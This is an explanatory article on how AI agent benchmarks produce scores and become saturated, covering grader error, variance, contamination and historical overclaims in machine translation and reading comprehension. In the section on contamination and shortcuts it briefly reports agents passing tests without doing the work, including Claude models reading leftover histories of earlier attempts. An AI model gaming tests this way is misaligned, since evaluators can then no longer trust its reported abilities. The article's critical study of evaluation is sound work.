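# Benchmark saturation and over-optimistic reports of AI agent capability

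## How an agent benchmark produces a score and how it saturates

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a code editor. Most public claims about what agents can do are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let people compare AI systems, and the result is usually a single percentage. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and customers and governments treat them as measures of ability. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025.

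Several widely quoted agent scores later proved misleading. Some were too high because agents had passed without doing the work, others were too low because the test marked good work as failure, and a few held only for one particular test setup. Once agents improve enough that the best systems all score about the same, a benchmark no longer shows which of them is better, and researchers call it saturated. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that the US standards agency published in January 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

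### One task, from instruction to percentage

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, including system administration, security and training machine-learning models. In one task, query-optimize, the agent must speed up a slow query written in SQL, the standard database language.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of every Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a container (a self-contained copy of a computer system with the files the task needs), a set of tests, and a reference solution (a known correct answer). The agent should never see the reference solution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that it is included to prove that the task can be solved and that the tests accept at least one correct answer.

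A run begins with a fresh container and the instruction. A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts, memory and retries. The scaffold runs the model's commands in the container and returns the terminal's output to the model. Terminal-Bench supplies a standard scaffold called Terminus 2, though developers often use their own. On query-optimize, an agent would typically read the query, time it, inspect the tables, try a rewrite and check that the new version still returns the same rows. This may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil later steps.

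When the agent stops, a grader decides whether the run succeeded. The grader can be a set of tests or rules, a person, or another model. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) describes the grader for query-optimize as a short test that runs the agent's query, measures the runtime and gives a pass if the time falls below a threshold. The test then discards the runtime. Such tests are fast and cheap, but they can fail valid answers that their writers did not foresee. For free-form answers such as a research summary, benchmark builders often use a model judge, which is a grader that is itself a language model. Model judges handle varied wording better, but their verdicts can change from run to run, and someone has to check them against human graders.

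The score is the percentage of the 89 tasks that the agent passes. Each task is therefore worth about 1.1 percentage points, and an agent that passes 70 tasks scores 78.7%.

### When a pass and a success come apart

The percentage measures ability only if two conditions hold. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names them in a checklist for benchmark builders. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent did the task.

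The SQL task would lack task validity if the container held a fast version of the query, because an agent could then pass by copying a file. It would also lack task validity if the database were missing, because nobody could do the work. It would lack outcome validity if the test timed the query without checking the rows it returned, because a query that returns nothing can be very fast.

Terminal-Bench has had faults of this sort. Anthropic describes tasks that require a script but don't specify where to save it, while the tests check only one location, so an agent can write a flawless script and still fail.

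A short formula shows what such errors do to a score. Let p be the true success rate, m the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. Then:

observed score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the correct work that the grader passes, and the second is the incorrect work it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation for model judges, but it holds for any pass/fail grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the correction based on it to Rogan and Gladen, whose 1978 paper was about estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

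Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks correctly, and the grader rejects 5% of correct work and accepts 20% of wrong work. Correct work adds 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 to the score and wrong work adds 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, so the published score is 65%, which is five percentage points too high.

The same grader can also reject correct work. A stronger agent produces less wrong work for the grader to accept and more correct work for it to reject. Lee and colleagues show that the two errors cancel when the true rate equals f/(f + m), which here is 80%. The score is too high below that point and too low above it, so a true 20% becomes 35% and a true 95% becomes about 91%. This makes weak and strong agents look more alike than they are, with every real gain of ten points appearing as 7.5.

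Anyone who knows m and f can recover the true rate from the score, in this case (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 60%. Estimating m and f requires people to grade answers by hand. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, it takes about 200 hand-graded answers to narrow the true rate to a range less than ten points wide. The same correction may not work for every agent, since their error rates need not be the same. If developers have trained an agent hard on making tests pass, the grader may accept more of its wrong work. If f rose from 0.20 to 0.40 for that agent alone, its score would go from 65% to 73% without it completing any more tasks.

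Rejections of correct work are often concentrated in particular tasks. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks always reject correct work, an agent that does everything right scores 70%. This is the effective ceiling, the highest score a system could earn by correct work alone, given the benchmark's broken tasks. Repeating the runs does not raise it. A score of 75% on this benchmark would be suspicious, because some of the passes must have come from something other than correct work. To find broken tasks, Anthropic suggests looking for those that a frontier model fails in every one of many attempts, which it says are more likely to be broken than hard.

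The hypothetical 30% is close to a real figure. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, or 31%. The maintainers released a repaired version, 2.1, in May 2026. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model in the company's Claude Code scaffold, according to the release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026). That is well short of 31 points, so agents must have sometimes passed many of the faulty tasks before the repair, or found them too hard even afterward. The old scores understated what agents could do, but the order of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues compared barely changed.

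### Chance and repeated tries

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, the score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random sample from all the tasks that could have been included. For a score s on n tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. An 80% score on 500 tasks, the size of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, has a standard error of 1.79 points, so the interval extends about 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. For the same score on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, it would extend more than eight points either way.

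These figures assume that the tasks are unrelated. If many come from the same code repository, an agent that handles that repository well will tend to pass them together, so 500 such tasks provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Comparing two agents task by task reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, since tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. These methods are standard, but *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reports that most published results still lack error bars.

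The agent also adds randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds at two settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the models were set to always choose the most probable next word, which in theory removes the randomness.

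One example is a pair of runs in which a model had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical in both runs for the first 93 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, and then the wording differed slightly. One run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine complete runs of the benchmark for each agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Many published comparisons use only one run per agent.

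Newer models' scores also vary between rounds. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can make whole programs run faster, the leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds. It ranked first each time, so rankings can be more stable than scores.

Repeated tries can also change what a score means. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would score about 50% with one try per task. If a task counts as passed when any of three independent tries succeeds, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the same agent would score about 87.5%. Researchers call the first figure pass@1 and the second pass@3, and a headline that omits the label can mislead readers badly.

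Retrying helps less than it would if tries were independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of tasks in one try and 76.2% when any of five tries counted. If each try on each task had been an independent 63.5% chance, five tries would have raised the score above 99%. Evidently, the model almost never solved many of the tasks, even with more tries. It solved only 49.1% of tasks on all five tries. So 49%, 64% and 76% are all accurate scores for the same agent. The highest is useful to a programmer who can check several attempts and keep one that works, while the lowest is closer to what matters for a customer-service agent, which has to be right with every customer.

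### Contamination, shortcuts, scaffolds and human baselines

Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, raises scores even when the grader is right about every run and the sample is large. Much training text comes from the public web, where benchmarks and their solutions circulate. Akhtar and colleagues cite one estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Checking an agent's output by hand does not expose contamination, because a remembered answer is still correct. It shows up when the agent does worse on new tasks.

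Scores also rise when agents find shortcuts, which are ways to pass a test without the ability being tested. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its Claude models gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts, which had been left in the environment. A simple fix for that problem is to start each run in a clean container. Evaluators find other shortcuts only by reading the record of what the agent did.

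The choice of scaffold more often lowers scores, because a poor one hides what the model can do. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote themselves, but 34.9% on the same tasks in another scaffold, R2E-Gym. That gap of almost 29 points is far larger than most of the differences between models that make the news. Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. Too little of it makes a model look weak, while a great deal of it, tuned to one benchmark, produces a score that ordinary users will not be able to reproduce. A developer that tunes its own model but runs a rival's with default settings widens the gap between them.

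A human baseline is the score or time that people achieve on the same tasks. It affects how the agent compares with people but not the agent's own score. If the people tested were few, hurried or new to the subject, the baseline is low and a claim that an agent has passed "human level" comes too early. A panel of hand-picked specialists raises the baseline and can delay that claim. Baselines are so often missing or inconsistent that Akhtar and colleagues left them out of their definition of saturation.

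### How a benchmark saturates

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed the top three models at 87.6%, 87.3% and 85.8% by 1 October 2026, less than five months after the repaired Terminal-Bench appeared. First and third place were 1.8 points apart, or less than two tasks. By Miller's formula, a score from a single pass through 89 tasks is uncertain by nearly seven points either way. Vals AI, a testing company, has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

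A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems, usually because their scores are near its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". They require that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, since a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Saturation in their sense can be good news, because if the benchmark was valid, the models have learned the task.

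The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. That gap of 1.0 point, with a standard error of 3.4 points, gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

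Of the 60 text-based benchmarks rated on the index, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how one estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions in their formula, instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. This makes the estimated error larger. If all 500 questions in MATH-500 are counted, its standard error falls to about 0.7 points and its index falls from 0.92 to about 0.14, which they would class as low. When they tested the formula with the full number of questions, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index also measures only the gap between the top scores, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, whose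 questions change regularly, got 0.99 with top scores around 79%. "Nearly half" is best read as the share of benchmarks on which the top scores were close together, given a generous estimate of the error.

The study also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of the formula, and that older ones were somewhat more saturated. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the puzzle set ARC-AGI, still distinguished between models after years of use. Akhtar and colleagues caution that the crowdsourced benchmarks in their sample were also older on average, so age may account for part of the difference.

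Among the 60 benchmarks, keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation. This surprised people who had expected secrecy to slow it, but the evidence is thin because only four of the benchmarks were private. A private test set guards against contamination, but models can still get better at the kind of question it contains. Few of the 60 were agent benchmarks, so the findings apply to agents with some caution.

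Scores vary across agent benchmarks. *Messier* (2026), which collects agent results from many benchmarks, reports a score of 0.97 out of 1 for function-calling, in which the agent must choose the right software command and fill in its details. That score uses the best result any model achieved on each task, so it may be higher than any single agent's score. Professional workflows remain difficult by the same measure.

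A benchmark can also stop ranking agents while its tasks could still provide information about their performance. Of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, 18 compare a measured quantity with a threshold, as query-optimize does. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* re-ran 13 of these with four models and kept the measurements. Pass-or-fail scores could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet 69% of the passing runs beat the reference solution, for which the scoring rule gives no extra credit.

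The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now replace tasks that are no longer useful. They count a task as saturated when every model of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. For version 4.0, they removed two saturated tasks and two whose solutions had become public, and they repaired 19 others. Scores on versions 4.0 and 2.1 are therefore not directly comparable, since they come from different tests.

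## Two earlier corrections: machine translation and reading comprehension

Misleading reports of what machines can do are much older than AI agents. In January 1954 newspapers across the United States announced that a computer had translated Russian into English, and in January 2018 they announced that computers could read better than people. The programs in both stories had produced the reported results, but those results showed much less than most readers concluded. An official committee corrected the impression left by the 1954 reports twelve years later. Researchers had published strong evidence against the 2018 claim six months before the headlines.

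### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them into an IBM 701 computer. Within seconds it printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Leon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University, organized the experiment with IBM, and his colleague Paul Garvin, a linguist, handled the language side. IBM counted more than 60 sentences, but the historian John Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, found only twelve in the press reports of the time.

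The program had six grammar rules and a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings. Each dictionary entry gave one or two English equivalents and a set of code numbers. Under the rules, these codes determined which equivalent the program printed and whether it changed the word order. The Russian stem ugl-, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code, 121, made the program check the next entry for 221 or 222. In one sentence the next entry was the ending -a, which carried 222, so the program printed the second equivalent, "angle".

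Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences themselves, and the dictionary held only the words those sentences needed. Most were short statements about organic chemistry that repeated a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal." None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. About a dozen dealt with general subjects, and for these Garvin fitted the codes to particular sentences. For example, one Russian verb could become "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code in the dictionary entry for the preceding word. The entry for the name Vladimir had the code for "appears", which produced the correct translation "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning."

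The output was genuine, since the program did look up the words and apply the rules. Hutchins thinks that with a larger vocabulary it could have translated many more chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns, but he sees no similar way to extend it to more general sentences. Newspapers preferred to print the general sentences because their readers could judge them more easily than the chemistry ones. In the terms now used for agent benchmarks, the demonstration lacked task validity, because a program could translate all 60 sentences without being able to translate Russian.

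### "Five, perhaps three, years"

The story made the front page of the New York Times the next morning. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) mentioned the 250-word vocabulary in its second paragraph, then added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told Plumb that a computer designed for translation should be ready within three to five years. Dostert forecast in the press release, which many papers copied word for word, that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages.

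Dostert also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 entries, or about 42 entries per rule. He was assuming, with no support from the experiment, that each rule would cover almost five times as many words in a system that had to deal with far more ambiguity.

In the press release, Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other, and he compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk. According to the release, even this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight. Hutchins found that very few reporters mentioned the missile comparison. All the reports gave the size of the vocabulary, but this did little to restrain expectations. Readers had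 no way of knowing that going from 250 words to a whole language was harder than building a bigger dictionary.

More careful accounts soon followed. A Christian Science Monitor editorial pointed out within a week that a language has several hundred thousand words, and in 1955 Jacob Ornstein wrote in Science that the publicity had wrongly suggested the problem was largely solved. Neither had much effect on sponsors. The Central Intelligence Agency gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years, through the National Science Foundation (NSF), and later nearly $1.5 million more. Other groups started work in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and abandoned it. The people closest to the demonstration therefore knew early that its method would not scale, but outsiders assumed for years that Georgetown's later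 systems used it.

### What ALPAC examined

By 1964 the agencies paying for machine translation research wanted to know what it was producing. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. ALPAC published *Language and Machines* in November 1966.

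Much of the report is about human translators. The committee decided that the government didn't need machine translation. English was already the main language of science, the supply of translators exceeded demand, and a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee also wondered whether the government was translating too much, since some translated Soviet journals had very few readers.

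It defined machine translation as turning source text into useful English without human translation or editing, and found that by this definition nobody had achieved it for general scientific writing. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown still needed people to correct the machine's text to make it useful, and the process was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In one comparison, people who read physics documents in raw machine translation were 21% slower than those who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

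Correcting machine translations made them more readable, but the Air Force's corrected translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for outside translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force system took an average of 109 days per document. ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." It recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science and pay for practical aids to human translators, such as specialized glossaries.

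The report also printed four recent machine translations of an article on space biology, which were full of untranslated Russian words and strings of alternatives such as "safe/not dangerous/secure". Below them it printed eleven tidy sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM system, and it called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

### Funding after the report, and the objections

American support for machine translation shrank gradually. Four months after the ALPAC report was published, Titus (1967), in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*, reported that the NSF office responsible had dropped its direct support, while the Air Force, the largest sponsor, had changed little. According to Slocum (1985), in *Machine Translation*, the United States had three government-funded projects left by 1973 and none by late 1975. Spending on long-term research in computational linguistics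 also fell, although the committee had wanted to increase it. The report was not the only cause of the decline. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had ended their projects before it appeared, and that Georgetown had received no funding since 1963.

Government research administrators attacked the report almost immediately. They told Titus that its data were about two years old and that the Air Force had kept improving its system since. They also disputed the claim that there was a surplus of translators. The committee had relied partly on a list of 523 people seeking translation work in the Washington area, but the list included freelancers who could not take full-time jobs, immigrants on visitors' visas and bilingual people untested on technical documents. The Air Force had advertised nationally for two translators and failed to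 fill either post.

The committee had also set a higher standard than some users needed. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, scientists were reading uncorrected machine translations. A manager there told Nelson (1967) that 16 to 20 of them had used the service regularly over two years. The service cost no less than human translation, but it was much faster, and the scientists were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty."

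Hutchins's more basic objection is that the comparison with 1954 was unfair. The recent systems had to translate an ordinary article that nobody had prepared them for, and two of the four were still experimental. The 1954 program had handled only sentences that its builders had chosen for it. Its inflated result had raised expectations too high, and comparing later systems with it made ten years of research look like a decline. The committee acknowledged that the old samples were simple or selected, but still used them to judge what later systems ought to have achieved.

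ALPAC was closer to the truth than its critics about when useful, unedited translation would arrive. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson in 1967 that freely usable machine translation was four to five years away, much the same forecast that Dostert had made thirteen years earlier. In 1985 Slocum still described the output of systems in commercial use as chaotic, even if understandable, but he also found customers who invested heavily in them because they saved time. ALPAC had considered only the US government's need to read Russian, and had little to say about companies that had to publish manuals in several languages. Its conclusion that the technology would not soon replace translators was sound, but many people overreached by inferring that machine translation was hopeless. Hutchins recalls that for years afterward an interest in the subject was almost shameful.

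### SQuAD and its human baseline

The 2018 claim came from a much better test. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. The researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to read a paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the answer to each, so every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, the answer to a question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity", from the phrase "falls under gravity". The researchers set aside a tenth of the articles as a test set, so a system could not pass by storing the answers in advance, as the 1954 program in effect had.

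SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and articles such as "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the system gave, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Not counting "the", the system's answer has four words, and two of them are right, so P is 0.5. It contains both words of the reference, so R is 1, and F1 is about 0.67. Its exact-match score is zero.

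Rajpurkar and colleagues took the human baseline from the test set's own reference answers. For each test question they collected at least two more answers from other crowdworkers, whom they advised to do five questions every two minutes. They treated the second answer to each question as the human attempt and graded it against the others, which gave 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the human "errors" were disagreements over where an answer should begin or end, as in the monsoon example. The comparison also slightly favored machines, because a system could match any of the three or more answers, while the human answer had one fewer to match.

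Other estimates of the human baseline differed. By 2018 the figures in use were 82.304% for exact match and 91.221% for F1, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, used another method and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%. The best published system at that time scored 77.8%, so by that measure it had nearly matched human performance more than a year before anyone announced that a system had done so.

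### "Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do"

In January 2018, Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, scored 82.44% on exact match in a Stanford reading test, and Microsoft scored 82.650%. Bloomberg ran the story as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), and other coverage was similar. Lee (2018), in *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, added basic reading comprehension to chess and Go as tasks at which AI had beaten humans, and wrote, "The robots are coming." The World Economic Forum's *These robots beat humans in the Stanford reading test* (2018) said that an AI had outscored "a human participant", as though one person had competed. Alibaba had a commercial interest in the result, and its own account, Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, said the underlying technology already answered shoppers' inquiries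 and might one day answer medical patients' questions.

Alibaba's lead over the human figure was 0.136 percentage points, or about 14 answers on a test of roughly 10,000 questions. Microsoft's lead was about 35 answers. By the standard formula for sampling error, a score of 82.4% on 10,000 questions is uncertain by about 0.75 points either way, several times Alibaba's lead. Narrowing that uncertainty to 0.136 points would take about 300,000 questions.

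The lead also existed only on exact match, which depends heavily on starting and ending each answer where the crowdworkers did. A system trained on tens of thousands of their answers can learn how they tend to choose those boundaries, while a person answering in 24 seconds has no particular reason to choose the same ones. On F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, machines did not pass the human score until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

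### Jia and Liang's distracting sentences

Even a large and certain lead would not have shown how the systems found the answers. Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, released in July 2017. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. It resembled the question but did not answer it or change the right answer.

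In their best-known example, a paragraph about American football says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game, and a leading system answered correctly. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. To make such sentences, Jia and Liang altered the names, numbers and key words in a question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and invented answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar.

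Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. In a harsher version, where the added words did not have to form a grammatical sentence, the average for four systems fell to 7%. Part of the drop to 36% came from the procedure, which tried several sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. Human scores also fell under this procedure, from about 93% to 80% on a sample of questions, a loss of 13 points compared with the systems' 39.

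The systems were evidently relying on a shortcut, finding the sentence that shared the most words with the question and taking a phrase of the right type from it. There was already a hint of this in the original SQuAD paper, where a simple statistical model with nothing like human comprehension picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time and made most of its mistakes in choosing the exact words within that sentence. Jia and Liang had not tested the systems that made the news in 2018, but their experiment showed that a system could score high on SQuAD with very shallow reading, and nobody who announced the 2018 results offered evidence that the new systems read differently.

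### Harder tests, soon passed

SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, addressed one cause of the problem. Every question in the first version had an answer in the paragraph, so a system could always pick the most likely phrase without checking whether it answered the question. The new version added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look like answerable ones, so a system also had to recognize when to give no answer. The best F1 score rose from 66.3% in May 2018 to 89.47% by March 2019, which was above the human figure. Passing it took ten months, compared with 25 for the first version.

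Other researchers tried to make a harder benchmark by combining many tests. GLUE, released in April 2018, averaged scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. By early July 2019, the best system had scored 88.4, against a human estimate of 87.1. GLUE's makers had already prepared a successor, SuperGLUE, with eight tasks chosen because machines still did badly on them. The strongest baseline was about 18 points behind the human score of 89.8. Systems from Microsoft and Google both passed that score around the beginning of January 2021, about twenty months after SuperGLUE's release.

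In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who had helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, and George Dahl of Google argued that making tests harder was not enough. They proposed four requirements, which they thought most existing benchmarks failed to meet. A good score should mean that a system can do the task, the reference answers should be correct and unambiguous, the test should be large enough to detect the differences that matter, and it should discourage systems that reproduce harmful social biases.

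They also objected to the popular remedy of collecting questions that current systems got wrong. This guarantees low scores for a while, but the questions may be odd or ambiguous, and may be poor evidence about ordinary use. The objection applies to Jia and Liang's sentences if people treat them as a benchmark to score well on. The sentences remain useful as an experiment on why systems succeed, although Bowman separately warned against citing such failures as evidence about newer models.

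### How far each correction reached

The agencies that paid for machine translation also sponsored ALPAC, so its findings directly affected budgets. Its report came late, after about $20 million of public spending by ALPAC's count, though Hutchins estimates that American machine translation research received closer to $12–13 million. The report's influence extended well beyond the question it had answered.

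Jia and Liang's correction came early and had no such force behind it. Liang was himself one of SQuAD's creators. Their paper changed how researchers built the next version of SQuAD, but the original leaderboard still showed machine scores approaching a human score, and reporters used that comparison. In late January 2018, two weeks after the headlines, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2018) rejected CNN's statement that computers were getting better than humans at reading. It quoted the test's creator, who said that even elementary school reading comprehension was harder. Three years later, the *AI Index* still attributed the human score to a group of people who had answered multiple-choice questions, although SQuAD has never had any.

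## Web agents: near-perfect scores, a stricter test, and near-perfect scores again

In late 2024 and early 2025, several companies announced web agents, which work through a browser, with success rates close to 90% on tasks at real websites. In April 2025 researchers tested six agents on harder tasks and had people grade the results. The best agent scored 61%. By the summer of 2026 the best agents were passing 97% of those harder tasks, also graded by people. Inflated scores explain only part of the drop from about 90% to 61%, and the later rise also has more than one cause.

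### WebVoyager and the launches built on it

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, GitHub and Google Flights. In one task, the agent has to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. It opens the live site, looks at screenshots, clicks, types and scrolls, and then reports an answer. Prices and pages change, so only 22.3% of the tasks came with a stable list of right answers. He and colleagues relied mainly on human graders but also tried a model judge, which was given the agent's answer and its last few screenshots. The judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time. Their own agent succeeded on 59.1% of the tasks.

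Within a year Browser Use, a start-up that makes open-source software for web agents, announced a score of 89.1%. Zunic reports in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* that the company dropped 55 tasks it considered impossible and moved expired dates forward by a year. A model judge then marked each run as a success, a failure or unknown, and staff rechecked the failures and unknowns.

Nobody rechecked the successes. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a review favors higher scores, because it corrects the judge's mistakes against the agent but not those in its favor. The paper also reports that many of the 55 dropped tasks were difficult but possible. Counting all 55 as failures would lower the score to about 81%, so dropping them can't have raised it by more than that difference. Zunic acknowledged that the judge was "not good", that some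 tasks were ambiguous and that the benchmark did not test how well an agent understands complicated pages, but he still thought it was the best benchmark available.

OpenAI launched its web agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 87% on WebVoyager, 58.1% on WebArena, which uses imitation websites, and 38.1% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a whole desktop computer. It described most WebVoyager tasks as "relatively simple". It also reported some repeated trials with more mixed results. Operator found a suitable concert hall in London in eight of ten tries when the prompt included hints about the site's filters, and in three of ten without them.

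OpenAI gave the details of the test in a separate document, *CUA eval extra information* (2025). GPT-4o was the judge, each run could take up to 200 steps, and OpenAI had removed 35 broken tasks. OpenAI also warned that results from different companies might not be comparable.

Companies measured their agents' scores in different ways. Kura, a start-up, reported 87% when it launched its agent, and Skyvern reported 85.85% for a new version of its own. Google's Project Mariner scored 83.5%, or 90.5% when it could search through alternative sequences of actions. Akkil and colleagues found that Google had three people grade each task, while Skyvern used only a model judge. Skyvern had also made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original asked for five. Steel.dev's *WebVoyager*, a public leaderboard, ranks these self-reported scores side by side.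 For one agent, Notte, it lists both the company's own figure of 86.2% and a score of 79.0% from a model judge.

Press coverage of Operator mostly reported its 87% score without the qualifications. OpenAI's own comparison showed that an earlier browser agent had reached the same score, so Operator's was a record only among agents that control a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Operator, an AI Agent for Web-Based Tasks* (2025) called it "new state-of-the-art performance", and Waters (2025), in *OpenAI Unveils 'Operator' AI for Performing Web Tasks*, wrote of "record-breaking performance", which he attributed to the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* did mention Mariner's higher score, but it took the gap between 87% on WebVoyager and 58.1% on WebArena to mean that the model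 "really shines with real-world websites". The article left out OpenAI's explanation that the WebVoyager tasks were simple.

### The April 2025 critique

Less than three months after Operator's launch, Xue, Qi and colleagues from Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) that the high scores had led to over-optimism. They had four objections to WebVoyager.

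The benchmark covered only 15 websites, far fewer than people use. The same task can be easy on one site and hard on another, depending on how the site is designed, so a high score on these 15 is weak evidence that an agent will do well on others.

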